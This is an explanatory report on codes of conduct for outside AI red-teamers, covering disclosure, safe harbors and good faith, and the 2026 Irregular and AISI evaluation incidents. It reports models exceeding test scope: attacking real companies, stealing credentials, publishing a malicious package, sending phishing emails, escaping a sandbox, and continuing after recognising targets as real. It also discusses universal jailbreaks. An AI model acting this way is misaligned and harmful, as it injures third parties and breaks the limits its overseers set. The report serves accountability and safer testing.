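# Codes of conduct for external AI red-teaming and the verification of their commitments

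## External red-teaming and the rules testers set themselves

External red-teaming is adversarial testing of an AI system by people who do not work for its developer, the company that builds or runs the system. These testers may be single researchers, university groups or specialist organisations. They try to make the system misbehave, record their methods and the system's outputs, and report the results to someone who can act on them, usually the developer. Testers gain knowledge that could harm the developer and the public, and some have published rules for their own behaviour. A set of these rules is a code of conduct, and each commitment in it is a pledge.

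Three pledges matter most for a tester who has found something dangerous. A pledge on defaults sets out what the tester will do unless a contract or instruction requires something else. A pledge against extortion bars the tester from using threats about how they will handle a finding to obtain payment or another benefit. A pledge on disclosure covers whom the tester will tell, how much and when. Anyone who wants to rely on these pledges also needs verification, meaning evidence beyond the tester's word that the tester kept them.

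*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of red-teaming back hundreds of years to warfare and religion, and the name to the US military, which by the 1960s used "red team" for a group that modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union. In computer security, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), a red team is authorised to imitate an attack on an organisation's systems. AI researchers broadened the term to cover a wider set of faults and to include outsiders who may lack the developer's consent. Codes of conduct matter here because outsiders without consent have no client to set their rules, as an authorised team does.

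### Flaws and jailbreaks

A flaw is any behaviour of an AI system that could cause harm. Examples include security vulnerabilities, such as a way to read another user's data, and a chatbot's tendency to encourage a distressed user's delusions. A jailbreak is an input or technique that makes a model produce what its safeguards should block. The most serious kind is the universal jailbreak, which works across a wide variety of harmful requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. Both are testers. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers as an independent researcher.

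The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, treats security vulnerabilities differently from behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a reproducible problem must be clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable, offer malicious actors meaningful help towards concrete, near-term harm, and have a specific, feasible technical fix. Universal jailbreaks qualify, but most of what Transluce studies counts as behavioural flaws, including flattery of users, manipulation and poor responses on mental health. The condition about a fix is important because keeping a flaw private gives the developer time to repair it. Where no repair is in sight, secrecy mainly keeps users from learning which product to avoid.

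### How a test runs

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest account from a developer's side. OpenAI has used outside testers for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. The developer first chooses the areas to test and the people to test them. It then decides which version of the model the testers will see, and gives them an interface, instructions and a format for their notes. Testers typically record each input and the model's output, the category of the finding, and a risk rating with the reason for it. The developer's staff combine these records and turn some into repeatable tests for later models.

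Ahmad and colleagues give four purposes for external red-teaming: finding new risks, stress-testing safeguards, drawing on specialist knowledge, and obtaining an independent assessment. For the first, they cite testers of GPT-4o's speech feature, who found cases where the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. For the second, they cite testers who got past DALL-E's defences against sexually explicit images, after which OpenAI strengthened the defences before deploying the system. The fourth purpose is harder to reconcile with the procedure. Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside experts strengthen trust by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest, but they also say that the developer's staff generally make the first decisions about what to test, although testers can later broaden the scope.

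The choice of model version also affects what a tester can find. An early snapshot without safeguards shows raw capabilities but gives a poor picture of the product the public will use. A released system gives an accurate picture, but only after users already have access to it. The choice also bears on testers' conduct, because a finding about an unreleased snapshot is confidential business information, whereas anyone with an account might accidentally discover a flaw in a released product.

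Early red-teaming exercises had no common rules for handling their findings. Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises, on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and a mixed set of models at the hacker conference DEF CON. Only three of the six gave the public specific examples of harmful behaviour. One led to the release of its full set of 38,961 attacks, but where testing concerned national security or publicly available models, the organisers judged the specifics too sensitive to share. These cases show that organisers decided what to disclose case by case. They cannot show how common each practice was, because the sample is small and depends on what companies chose to disclose. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) adds that AI red teams often have no explicit accountability mechanisms, whereas cybersecurity has habits of mutual responsibility.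 Little had changed by September 2026, when NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described outside evaluators working without a uniform set of rules and in an unequal power relationship with the companies they assess.

### Contracted, invited and uninvited testers

Contracted testers have an agreement with the developer for a particular piece of work. One example is SecureBio, an organisation that assesses whether AI models could help someone misuse biology. It tests models before release and asks for snapshots as close as possible to the public version. It also asks for versions without safety filters, so that it can measure what the model could do if the safeguards failed. It requests money to cover its costs for some engagements and accepts none for others. Contracted testers tend to have the deepest access and the clearest permission, and they give up some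 freedom to speak in exchange.

A contract gives a tester limited influence over what the developer does next. FAR.AI does pre-deployment testing for many frontier developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that, in its experience, companies listen but dispute how severe a flaw is, decide for themselves when to fix it, and don't guarantee that they will act.

Invited testers respond to an open or selective call. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes that pay for qualifying reports of jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which limits what they may say about the work. Testers can also enter contests. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prize money for people who jailbreak leading companies' models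 in the firm's public arena. Bounties and prizes depend on success, so an invited tester can work for weeks and earn nothing.

Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) on 27 July 2026 in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026). For the academic part of the alliance, Microsoft has made unrestricted gifts, with no deliverables attached, to 18 university labs on six continents. Pistorius (2026) puts the gift to the University of Washington at $25,000. For the operational part, the company is building a network of specialists in particular languages, regions and technical fields who can join its red-teaming directly. The announcement contains no rules of conduct for members of either part, including rules on whom a lab should tell if it finds a serious flaw with EXTRA money, or how long to wait before making it public.

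Uninvited testers have no agreement with the developer beyond the terms that every user accepts. They work on the released product, usually without pay, and have the weakest legal position. Looking for harmful outputs breaks many developers' usage policies. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that developers may suspend or close the accounts of researchers who do it, and that few offer an adequate appeal. Some developers offer a safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue or ban testers who follow stated rules. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that standard security channels often explicitly exclude jailbreaks, which leaves it unclear whether the promise covers jailbreak testing. They say that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have.

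One exception is the unpaid programme Anthropic opened in 2026 for cyber jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5, which anyone can join without an NDA. People also move between the three positions. A researcher who is rejected by a bounty programme, or who refuses its NDA, may still test the same model from an ordinary account, with far less protection.

### Why a working jailbreak calls for rules

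The first danger is to the public, because if a universal jailbreak leaks before the developer has blocked it, anyone who can copy it can use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help with weapons and attack planning, so demand already exists. A tester who stores findings carelessly could do the same damage as a malicious one.

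Publication can also harm the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount that an alleged jailbreak, confined to cyber tasks, led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside red-teaming, and a public jailbreak spoils that claim. A tester with an unpublished jailbreak therefore holds something the company would pay to control, and can be tempted to use it as leverage even without having set out with bad intentions.

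Researchers can also sell jailbreaks to other buyers. Anthropic has argued, in a passage that Barton-Cooper and Gleave take up, that without legitimate and well-paid channels a malicious researcher may prefer the black market to the affected company. This argument rests on incentives, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite no documented sale by a red-teamer. They have firmer evidence about the effects of frustration. They point to an independent researcher who published six Microsoft vulnerabilities, and treat the case as a warning of what follows when companies make legal threats or break good-faith commitments.

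A rule that testers never disclose their findings would remove most of these dangers, but unreported flaws would go unfixed. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) states that many researchers do not report what they find, or tell one developer and overlook others whose systems share the flaw. Academic competition can instead encourage researchers to publish too soon. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk on legal protection for testers, the speaker described academics who want to post a finding on social media before a rival does. Testers' rules have to address both problems, usually through coordinated disclosure, in which the tester tells the developer privately first and publishes later, on agreed or announced terms. The period between the two is called the embargo.

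### Four layers of rules

The law sets outer limits for every tester, for instance on breaking into computers and on blackmail, but it differs between countries and fits AI testing poorly in places. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, justified its AI safe harbor by saying that AI testing often falls outside traditional disclosure frameworks, which creates legal ambiguity. An uninvited tester may not be able to get a firm answer in advance about whether a particular test is lawful.

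A contract binds only those who sign it, and it can be far more specific. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's weapons-related bounty, which bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without express consent. OpenAI's bounty NDA covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. Such clauses protect against premature leaks, but they leave unclear whether a tester may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness, since that company is not a party to the agreement.

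Platform terms apply to everyone with an account. The developer writes and enforces them, mainly by suspending users, so they restrain testers far more than they guide them. A developer can soften these terms by offering a safe harbor. Companies that adopt HackerOne's version commit to treating good-faith AI research as authorised, refraining from legal action and granting limited exemptions from restrictive terms (Help Net Security, *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, 2026). This commitment binds the company and covers only systems it owns or controls.

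A voluntary code is the least binding of the four layers, since the tester writes it and can change it. It is useful in cases the other layers leave open. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He had no contract with the company specifying how long to wait, and its instructions gave no steps beyond the email address. Only a rule he had set himself could have settled in advance whether to approach other developers, inform a government or eventually publish.

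A tester can also use a code to take on duties to people outside any contract. Transluce, for example, reserves the right to pass details of a vulnerability to other developers whose systems may share it. Because the code is public, a developer can read it before granting access, and anyone can later compare it with what the tester did. Bounty agreements rarely allow that comparison, because the work stays confidential.

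When the layers conflict, the others normally override the code. Transluce says that if an NDA or other binding terms prevent it from following its policy, it will try in good faith to keep to the spirit of the policy within those terms. Someone who reads only the code therefore cannot tell which rules governed a given test.

### What testers have published

A short search of the web, the news and research papers, including searches aimed at LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, found no published code that combines pledges on defaults, extortion and disclosure. Such a code may still exist, since the search did not cover the related EA Forum or the policies of commercial red-teaming firms such as Mindgard and HiddenLayer. The search did find a few texts that each cover part of what such a code would contain.

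One of these sets of rules, AEF-1, applies to more than one organisation. AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of organisations that assess AI systems. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026), who thinks its rules on conflicts of interest are full of loopholes, describes it as about 19 pages long with a checklist. The evaluation non-profit METR attached the checklist to a report in May 2026. SecureBio and Transluce have each published their own text that builds on AEF-1 or follows from it.

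| Code or policy | Whom it binds | Since | Defaults | Extortion | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Evaluators that adopt it | In use by May 2026 | Yes, on independence and control of the evaluation | No clause reported | Yes: conflicts of interest, plus a duty to publish a policy on vulnerabilities |
| SecureBio's principles | SecureBio, in every model assessment | Undated | Yes, on access, methods and the write-up | None | Yes: funding, access, methods and results, with hazardous details held back |
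| Transluce's policy | Transluce | August 2026 (version 1.0) | In part, on handling flaws after discovery | None | Yes: developer first for most security vulnerabilities, case by case for behavioural flaws |

Transluce words its defaults loosely, stating what it "will generally" do and then listing exceptions, including hazardous information, binding agreements, and developers that offer no safe harbor or have a record of retaliating against researchers. SecureBio's wording is firmer, with several sentences that begin "we never" or "we do not", but these promises concern its relations with developers and the integrity of its tests. Neither text sets a general limit on how far a tester may go once a safeguard has failed.

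The extortion column may be empty because these organisations wrote their rules to protect findings from pressure by developers. SecureBio refuses any funding that depends on its results, which stops a company from buying a favourable report. This rule also makes one crude form of extortion harder, since a tester bound by it cannot take money for softening a result. But none of the clauses mentions a tester threatening to publish a flaw unless the developer buys further services.

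Several related documents resemble codes of conduct for testers but bind someone else or nobody. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks frontier companies to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and accept no reward contingent on findings. Longpre and Appel's 34-author proposal includes a voluntary checklist for third-party evaluators. The nearest match on LessWrong, *Legitimising AI Red-Teaming by Public*, suggests ways to bring public jailbreaking out of its grey area. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* binds OpenAI itself when it finds flaws in other companies' products or in open-source code. Under the policy, OpenAI avoids public bug trackers by default and generally forgoes bug bounties, a common form of payment for finding flaws. OpenAI, however, is a developer with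 its own security staff.

All three texts in the table come from a small group of connected organisations. SecureBio helped to write AEF-1, Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with one of the standard's requirements, and Transluce's head of governance chairs the Forum. The texts bind established organisations that often have contracts and contacts inside the companies they test. The search found no equivalent for people who jailbreak models from ordinary accounts, and no contract governs their conduct.

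## Default conduct during a test

Most of SecureBio and Transluce's rules cover access, independence and the handling of findings. The usual rules for conduct during a test come from penetration testing, in which a company pays people to attack its own computers. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary from October 2026, lists the standard terms. The two sides define the targets, list the excluded systems, specify the credentials and write down stop conditions. The tester must give notice if they encounter production data, which is the live data of a working business, and both sides agree how long to keep evidence and when to destroy it. A contracted tester can put these terms into the contract, but they are optional for an uninvited tester, who has no contract, unless a published pledge covers them.

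### Authorisation and scope

Before starting, a tester confirms that someone with the authority to permit the test has done so. Permission, whether from a contract or a safe harbor, covers only the systems of the company that gives it. This limit has become more important with AI agents, which are models that operate software and act on their own, because an agent under test can reach a third party's computer without any decision by the tester.

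The scope then sets out what the tester may do with the permission. An evaluation that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began on 25 July 2026 shows how a careful scope can still leave a gap. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI named the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. It also gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but did not tell them how they could use it. AISI later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose actions included registering accounts with outside internet services. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake personas during AISI's testing and sent phishing emails to real software developers.

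AISI thinks the missing instruction may have been a contributing cause. Its list of targets was sound, but agents also need rules about the methods they may use, including which outside services they may contact and whether they may open accounts there.

### Isolation and stopping

When testers run a model without its usual safeguards, isolation has to prevent the harm that those safeguards would prevent in a released product. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) lists precautions that could have prevented the company's accidents or made them less likely, including checking every path to the internet before a test begins, monitoring the logs in real time, and reviewing transcripts and network records more thoroughly.

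A tester who reaches a real system, or real people's data, should stop at once. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and within roughly an hour AISI had stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity. But the evaluation had begun three days earlier. Testers can keep a pledge to stop only if someone monitors the test closely enough to know when to stop.

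### Proof, storage and accidents

Once a tester has shown that a flaw exists, collecting more material adds risk and little knowledge. On a computer system, evidence of access is normally enough, and copying the accessible records exposes people who had no part in the test. For a jailbreak, it is normally enough to keep the output that shows the safeguard failed, with the dangerous details removed. Barton-Cooper followed this practice when he sent SpaceXAI redacted evidence about a chemical weapon.

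Storage is harder because deleting harmful outputs quickly protects the public from a leak but also destroys the evidence of anything that went wrong. Anthropic discovered its accidents only because it could go back through the records of 141,006 test runs. The SC Media commentary argues that every evaluation should leave a "receipt" showing what version ran, under which configuration, who approved it and what changed, much like the records engineers keep of software changes. A tester could limit both risks by deleting or encrypting dangerous outputs while keeping configuration records and network logs for much longer.

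The last step is to report accidents. Disclosure policies mostly cover flaws in the developer's model, but an accident is a fault in the tester's own work, which gives the tester a reason not to report it. The people who most need to know may also be outsiders who never agreed to the test and don't know it happened.

### What the safe harbors ask of each side

A group of 23 researchers published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* in March 2024 and supported it with an open letter to AI companies. The terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney then often prohibited independent testing for harmful outputs. Several companies offered legal protection to people looking for traditional security faults, such as unauthorised access to accounts, but most did not extend it to wider safety research.

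The researchers asked companies for two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research. In the United States, this would limit companies' use of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts bypassing technical protections. A technical safe harbor would protect the same research from account suspension, because researchers who are safe from lawsuits can still lose access they need for other work. Both commitments would cover attempts to produce any output that the terms of service prohibit.

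In return, researchers would have to obey the law and follow the company's vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets the rules for outsiders who look for flaws. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, some of the researchers summarised these duties as preserving privacy and avoiding harm to users or disruption of the business. They also suggested ways to keep malicious users from claiming the protection. A company could let trusted universities or non-profits decide which accounts to authorise, or offer a transparent appeal to people whose accounts it had suspended during research.

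After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI expanded its safe harbor to include "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety. Cohere already allowed adversarial attacks on its service if testers disclosed what they found, but it made no explicit legal promise. The proposal applied only to released systems, so it did not cover firms that test models before launch.

In January 2026, HackerOne announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which turned the idea into a standard text that its customers can adopt. It accompanies the company's 2022 Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which covers research on conventional software. According to Help Net Security, a company that adopts the new text authorises good-faith research, gives up legal action over it, and agrees to support researchers if third parties bring claims related to authorised work. This last commitment adds to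 the 2024 proposal, which concentrated on threats from the developer itself.

Help Net Security mentions good faith and responsible disclosure but lists no separate duties for researchers. HackerOne's exemptions from restrictive terms are "limited", a weaker promise than the protection from suspension that the researchers had requested in 2024. The framework covers only the adopter's own systems, so a tester whose agent strays onto another company's server is no longer doing authorised research and probably also loses the promised support against that company's claims.

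### Who decides whether a tester acted in good faith

All these protections depend on good faith, which the 2024 paper defines using guidance that the US Department of Justice issued in 2022. Under that guidance, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to promote security or safety. The paper extends this definition to any unwanted behaviour that a company's usage policy would normally forbid.

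The condition about avoiding harm concerns conduct, so another person can use logs and correspondence to check whether a tester met it. Purpose is much harder to establish, because a researcher testing a safeguard and a criminal looking for a way past it may type exactly the same things and differ only in what they do afterwards.

In 2024, according to the Knight Institute post, companies "like Meta and Anthropic" reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Under such a clause, a company embarrassed by a finding also decides whether the researcher deserves protection. The company may decide fairly, but the researcher cannot know this when choosing whether to run the test.

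Under the proposal, a researcher accused of breaking the law could justify the work in court afterwards, and independent third parties could help review disputes over accounts. A court is independent of the developer but slow and expensive, which leaves a student with an ordinary account poorly protected. HackerOne's framework gives both sides a shared definition, which should reduce disputes, but Help Net Security mentions no independent body to settle those that remain.

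Developers have a reasonable argument for keeping some discretion. Anyone caught misusing a model can claim to be a researcher, and a company that must wait for an outside ruling may be unable to stop a dangerous user in time. According to the 2024 proposal, malicious users would gain nothing from protection because it depends entirely on later proof of lawful conduct and proper disclosure. This works better for legal liability than for suspension, since a company has to decide whether to suspend an active account before the proof exists. Suspending first and offering a prompt independent appeal would address much of both sides' concern.

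The 2024 paper reports that researchers who are uncertain about the judge may also choose milder attacks than the risks call for, or share findings only with close contacts. These observations come from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, so they illustrate the problem but do not show how common it is.

Neither a developer nor a court can treat a tester's good faith as a substitute for a third party's permission. An honest tester with a contract may still break into the systems of a company that never agreed to a test, as happened several times in 2026.

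### What went wrong at Irregular

Irregular, an Israeli firm founded in 2023, tests models for major developers before release. In a typical test, its staff instruct a model to carry out a cyberattack, tell it that the environment is safe, and score its performance, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. Irregular reported in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in mid-August 2026, that a round of testing involves thousands of simulations or more, with a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours.

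Two mistakes combined to cause models from several developers to attack a real internet domain in a small number of runs. First, the test machines had live internet access, although the instructions to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models stated that there was none. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Second, Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched the real domain. The simulated target had its own internal addresses, which Irregular says it included in the instructions, and most runs stayed on those addresses.

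Anthropic found six runs with unauthorised access to real systems, which it groups into three incidents. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company with the same name as the fictional target, extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it in the roughly one hour it was available. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

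The models' written reasoning shows that they did not reliably stop themselves. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually identified the system as real and continued the attack. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded again that everything was simulated. The research model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic sees a pattern consistent with better behaviour in newer models, but cautions that these were isolated incidents with no controlled comparison. Because the model did not stop in five of the six runs, testers need a person or an automatic control to enforce a stop condition.

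The two companies' accounts differ on how widespread the fault was. Irregular traces all the public disclosures to one issue in "a single evaluation scenario", while Anthropic writes that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Both could be right that the cause was shared, but if Anthropic is right about the scenarios, the open internet connection affected more than one test, and replacing one company name would not have been enough.

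### When each company knew and spoke

Anthropic started looking after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That attack was separate from OpenAI's incident at Irregular, as OpenAI states. In the Hugging Face case, the models escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. At Irregular, a misconfiguration had left the environment connected to the internet, and OpenAI's model used a basic weakness to get into a website. The Indian Express article confuses the two in its opening, which describes an OpenAI model that had "gone rogue" and then names Irregular as the common factor in all the incidents.

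Google's case became public last, on 18 September, when the company confirmed a newspaper report. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* included Irregular's statement that it had informed the relevant developers in late July.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's incidents takes place | Anthropic |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems | The Business Times |
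| 23–24 July | Anthropic starts its review, stops all cyber evaluations and identifies its three incidents | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three affected organisations | Anthropic |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Late July | Irregular notifies the other developers, on dates it has not specified | The Business Times |
| 30 July | Anthropic goes public | Anthropic |
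| 4 August | OpenAI goes public | OpenAI |
| By 7 August | Meta confirms a case | Martin |
| Mid-August | Irregular publishes its own account | Irregular |
| 18 September | Google confirms its cases | The Business Times |

Some reports simplify this sequence. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) says that Irregular told all four developers in late July and that all the incidents happened in May. But Anthropic says that its earliest incidents happened in April and that it informed Irregular. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* supports Anthropic on the second point, reporting that, according to Irregular, Anthropic discovered the problem first. Meta, by contrast, learned of its case from Irregular and promised a full report once it had collected the facts.

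Irregular disclosed much less than its clients. On 7 August, Martin reported that the firm had declined to say whether any clients beyond Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. A spokesperson said there were "no current open issues", but would not clarify whether this meant faulty settings or undisclosed incidents. The firm also did not answer when asked whether its continuing investigation concerned further incidents.

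If Irregular told all the affected developers in late July, it already knew about Google's cases when the spokesperson declined to answer. In its mid-August account, Irregular also said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not confirm anything until a month later. Irregular may have felt bound to let each client speak first. As a result, readers in August had good reason to think three developers were involved, when there were four.

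The mid-August account gave no total number of incidents. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared cause does not turn several break-ins into one incident. He also noticed that Irregular explained the matching name in three ways. It blamed human oversight, then pointed out that the domain was little known, and later warned that new domains can appear after a test has been designed. Checking names again before each run, one of the remedies Irregular proposed, would fix only the last of these problems. Adding up the developers' own figures does not produce a total either, because several models attacked the same domain and that victim would be counted more than once.

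### Who owed which duty

**Containment.** Irregular built and ran the environment, so the duty to isolate it fell first on Irregular. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, accepted in November that staff had not set up the isolation controls as intended, and blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said the repair was straightforward and the firm made it the same day. If the repair was that easy, checking the controls before the test should have been easy too. A tester that pledges containment must also be willing to miss a client's deadline if it has not finished checking them.

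The developers shared this duty because they supplied models without the safeguards they use in released products. Anthropic believes those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. It accepts that it could have checked the internet connections and reviewed the logs more thoroughly, and it has committed to fixing the problems as if the responsibility were its own. Its prompt did not limit where Claude could look for the hidden information.

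Irregular defends its monitoring by pointing out that logs from a hacking test are full of attacks, so ordinary alarms also flag permitted activity. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It is hard for staff to judge whether a particular attack is legitimate, but this defence is much less persuasive for failures of isolation, because any connection to the public internet from a supposedly sealed machine indicates a fault, whatever the model is doing. Experts whose views Globes summarises similarly said that monitoring could have detected the connection in time to stop the test.

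Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests. This is the safest default, but it may not last. Lahav and AISI both argue that some hacking abilities are best tested with controlled internet access, because real attackers can use the internet. A code that banned all access would then exclude useful tests. A better rule would forbid any connection that the tester and the developer have not both agreed to in writing and checked beforehand.

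**Notice to the victims.** The affected organisations had not agreed to anything, and some had lost credentials that they needed to replace. Anthropic contacted the three organisations in its case on Monday 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. The two it reached had not detected the intrusions and might never have known about them without this notice. Google says it made sure that the three organisations in its case were aware, and that it also notified the authorities. OpenAI reports that the affected third parties in its case were notified, but does not say who notified them.

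Irregular states twice in its account that the affected parties were notified, contrary to The Record's report that the account did not say whether victims had been told. Irregular did not give dates or the number of organisations. The tester and the developer can each assume that the other has notified the affected parties, so a contract should name who is responsible and set a deadline.

Notifying victims also allows them to protect others. In October 2026, agents in a test involving another company, Trajectory Labs, probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's public report, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, states that the agents accessed no private data.

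**Notice to other clients.** Only Irregular could notify its other clients, because Anthropic had no way of knowing who else had used the same environment. Irregular told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, which is quick, but this depended on the firm's willingness and its ability to trace old runs. The SC Media commentary finds no such duty in current contracts, which cover a single engagement and leave out the infrastructure that several clients share. It proposes giving clients the right to ask, months later, whether their tests used a configuration that turned out to be faulty. Confidentiality clauses could restrict such notice, but a tester can describe a fault in its own system without naming the client that found it.

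OpenAI announced that it would review how it agrees scope with outside testers, sets stop conditions and handles notice of incidents. Both OpenAI and Anthropic continued to work with Irregular after it reported the fault. This is some encouragement for other testers, who might otherwise expect to lose the contract if they are honest.

No common rule required these companies to tell the public, and they disagreed about what was needed. Anthropic published six days after it identified its incidents, and OpenAI published six days after Irregular's warning. Google waited about seven weeks and then only confirmed what a newspaper had found. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google argued no announcement was necessary because its safety checks had worked as intended. Those checks took effect after Gemini had entered three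 companies' systems. Even if the model behaved well from then on, the test's isolation had failed, and other testers could have used that information to examine their own environments.

A short delay is reasonable because victims need time to replace credentials and repair their systems, and publishing too much detail could expose them to further attacks. Anthropic held back most of its transcripts for this reason. Once the victims are safe, the main reason left for silence is to protect the reputations of the tester and the developer.

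The wider record is poor. The AI security company Manifold compiled 59 public reports of AI agents causing harm that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and that fewer than a quarter of the reports fully disclosed the root cause. Manifold benefits from concern about the subject, and its measure combines the time taken to detect an incident with the time taken to disclose it. Anthropic would score badly on this measure because it announced its April incidents more than two months after they happened, even though it published within a week of finding them. A pledge on accidents should therefore set separate time limits for detecting an incident and for reporting it.

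AISI came closer to a usable model in August. The Record notes that its technical report named the AI models, gave the number, nature and detection times of the incidents, and committed AISI to an independent review. Irregular's account had no dates, no names of the people responsible for the repairs and no criteria for judging whether the repairs had worked. Woodward concluded that an outside reader could not disprove anything in it.

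## Reporting flaws to developers and the public

Irregular had to report faults in its own test environment. Testers more often have to report a flaw in a developer's model, usually through coordinated disclosure, in which they report the flaw privately first and publish it after an embargo. Security researchers developed this procedure for ordinary software, where usually one party is responsible for a flaw and a patch can remove it. AI testers have adopted the procedure, and they disagree about how long the embargo should last, as security researchers long have.

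### From private report to publication

The tester first writes a report that the developer can act on. Mindgard, a company that red-teams AI systems, has a *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* for flaws it finds outside its paid work. Under this policy, the report covers the flaw's impact, the affected versions, the steps that reproduce it, a minimal demonstration and suggested remedies. When OpenAI reports a flaw in another company's software, a security engineer who did not find it reviews the report before it goes out.

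The developer should then acknowledge the report. In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four partner agencies published advice for companies, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. According to SecureWorld's *Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure*, the agencies set a target of two to three business days for acknowledging and assessing a report. Mindgard asks for an acknowledgement within seven days. The agencies also advise against blanket NDAs, which damage trust and keep the rest of the industry from learning about the flaw.

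Next, the developer's staff reproduce the flaw, judge its severity and prepare a fix. The tester can help by checking that the fix works. Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for unknown flaws, offers this help to every company it reports to. In a 2019 explanation of its policy, still current in July 2025, the team mentions several first patches that were incomplete or introduced another flaw.

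Finally, the developer and the researchers settle when to publish. In its HackerOne terms for outside researchers, Anthropic supports their right to publish but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until the company gives written permission. Under terms like these, a slow reply from the developer delays disclosure.

Some developers never reply. Mindgard tries to contact them at least three times, by different routes, over 30 days or more. It may then ask an outside coordinator for help before moving towards publication. The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States that has accepted reports since 1988. It forwards a report to every affected company, negotiates the timing and publishes a notice. A coordinator is most useful to a tester the developer does not know, since a company is less likely to ignore CERT/CC than a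 stranger's email.

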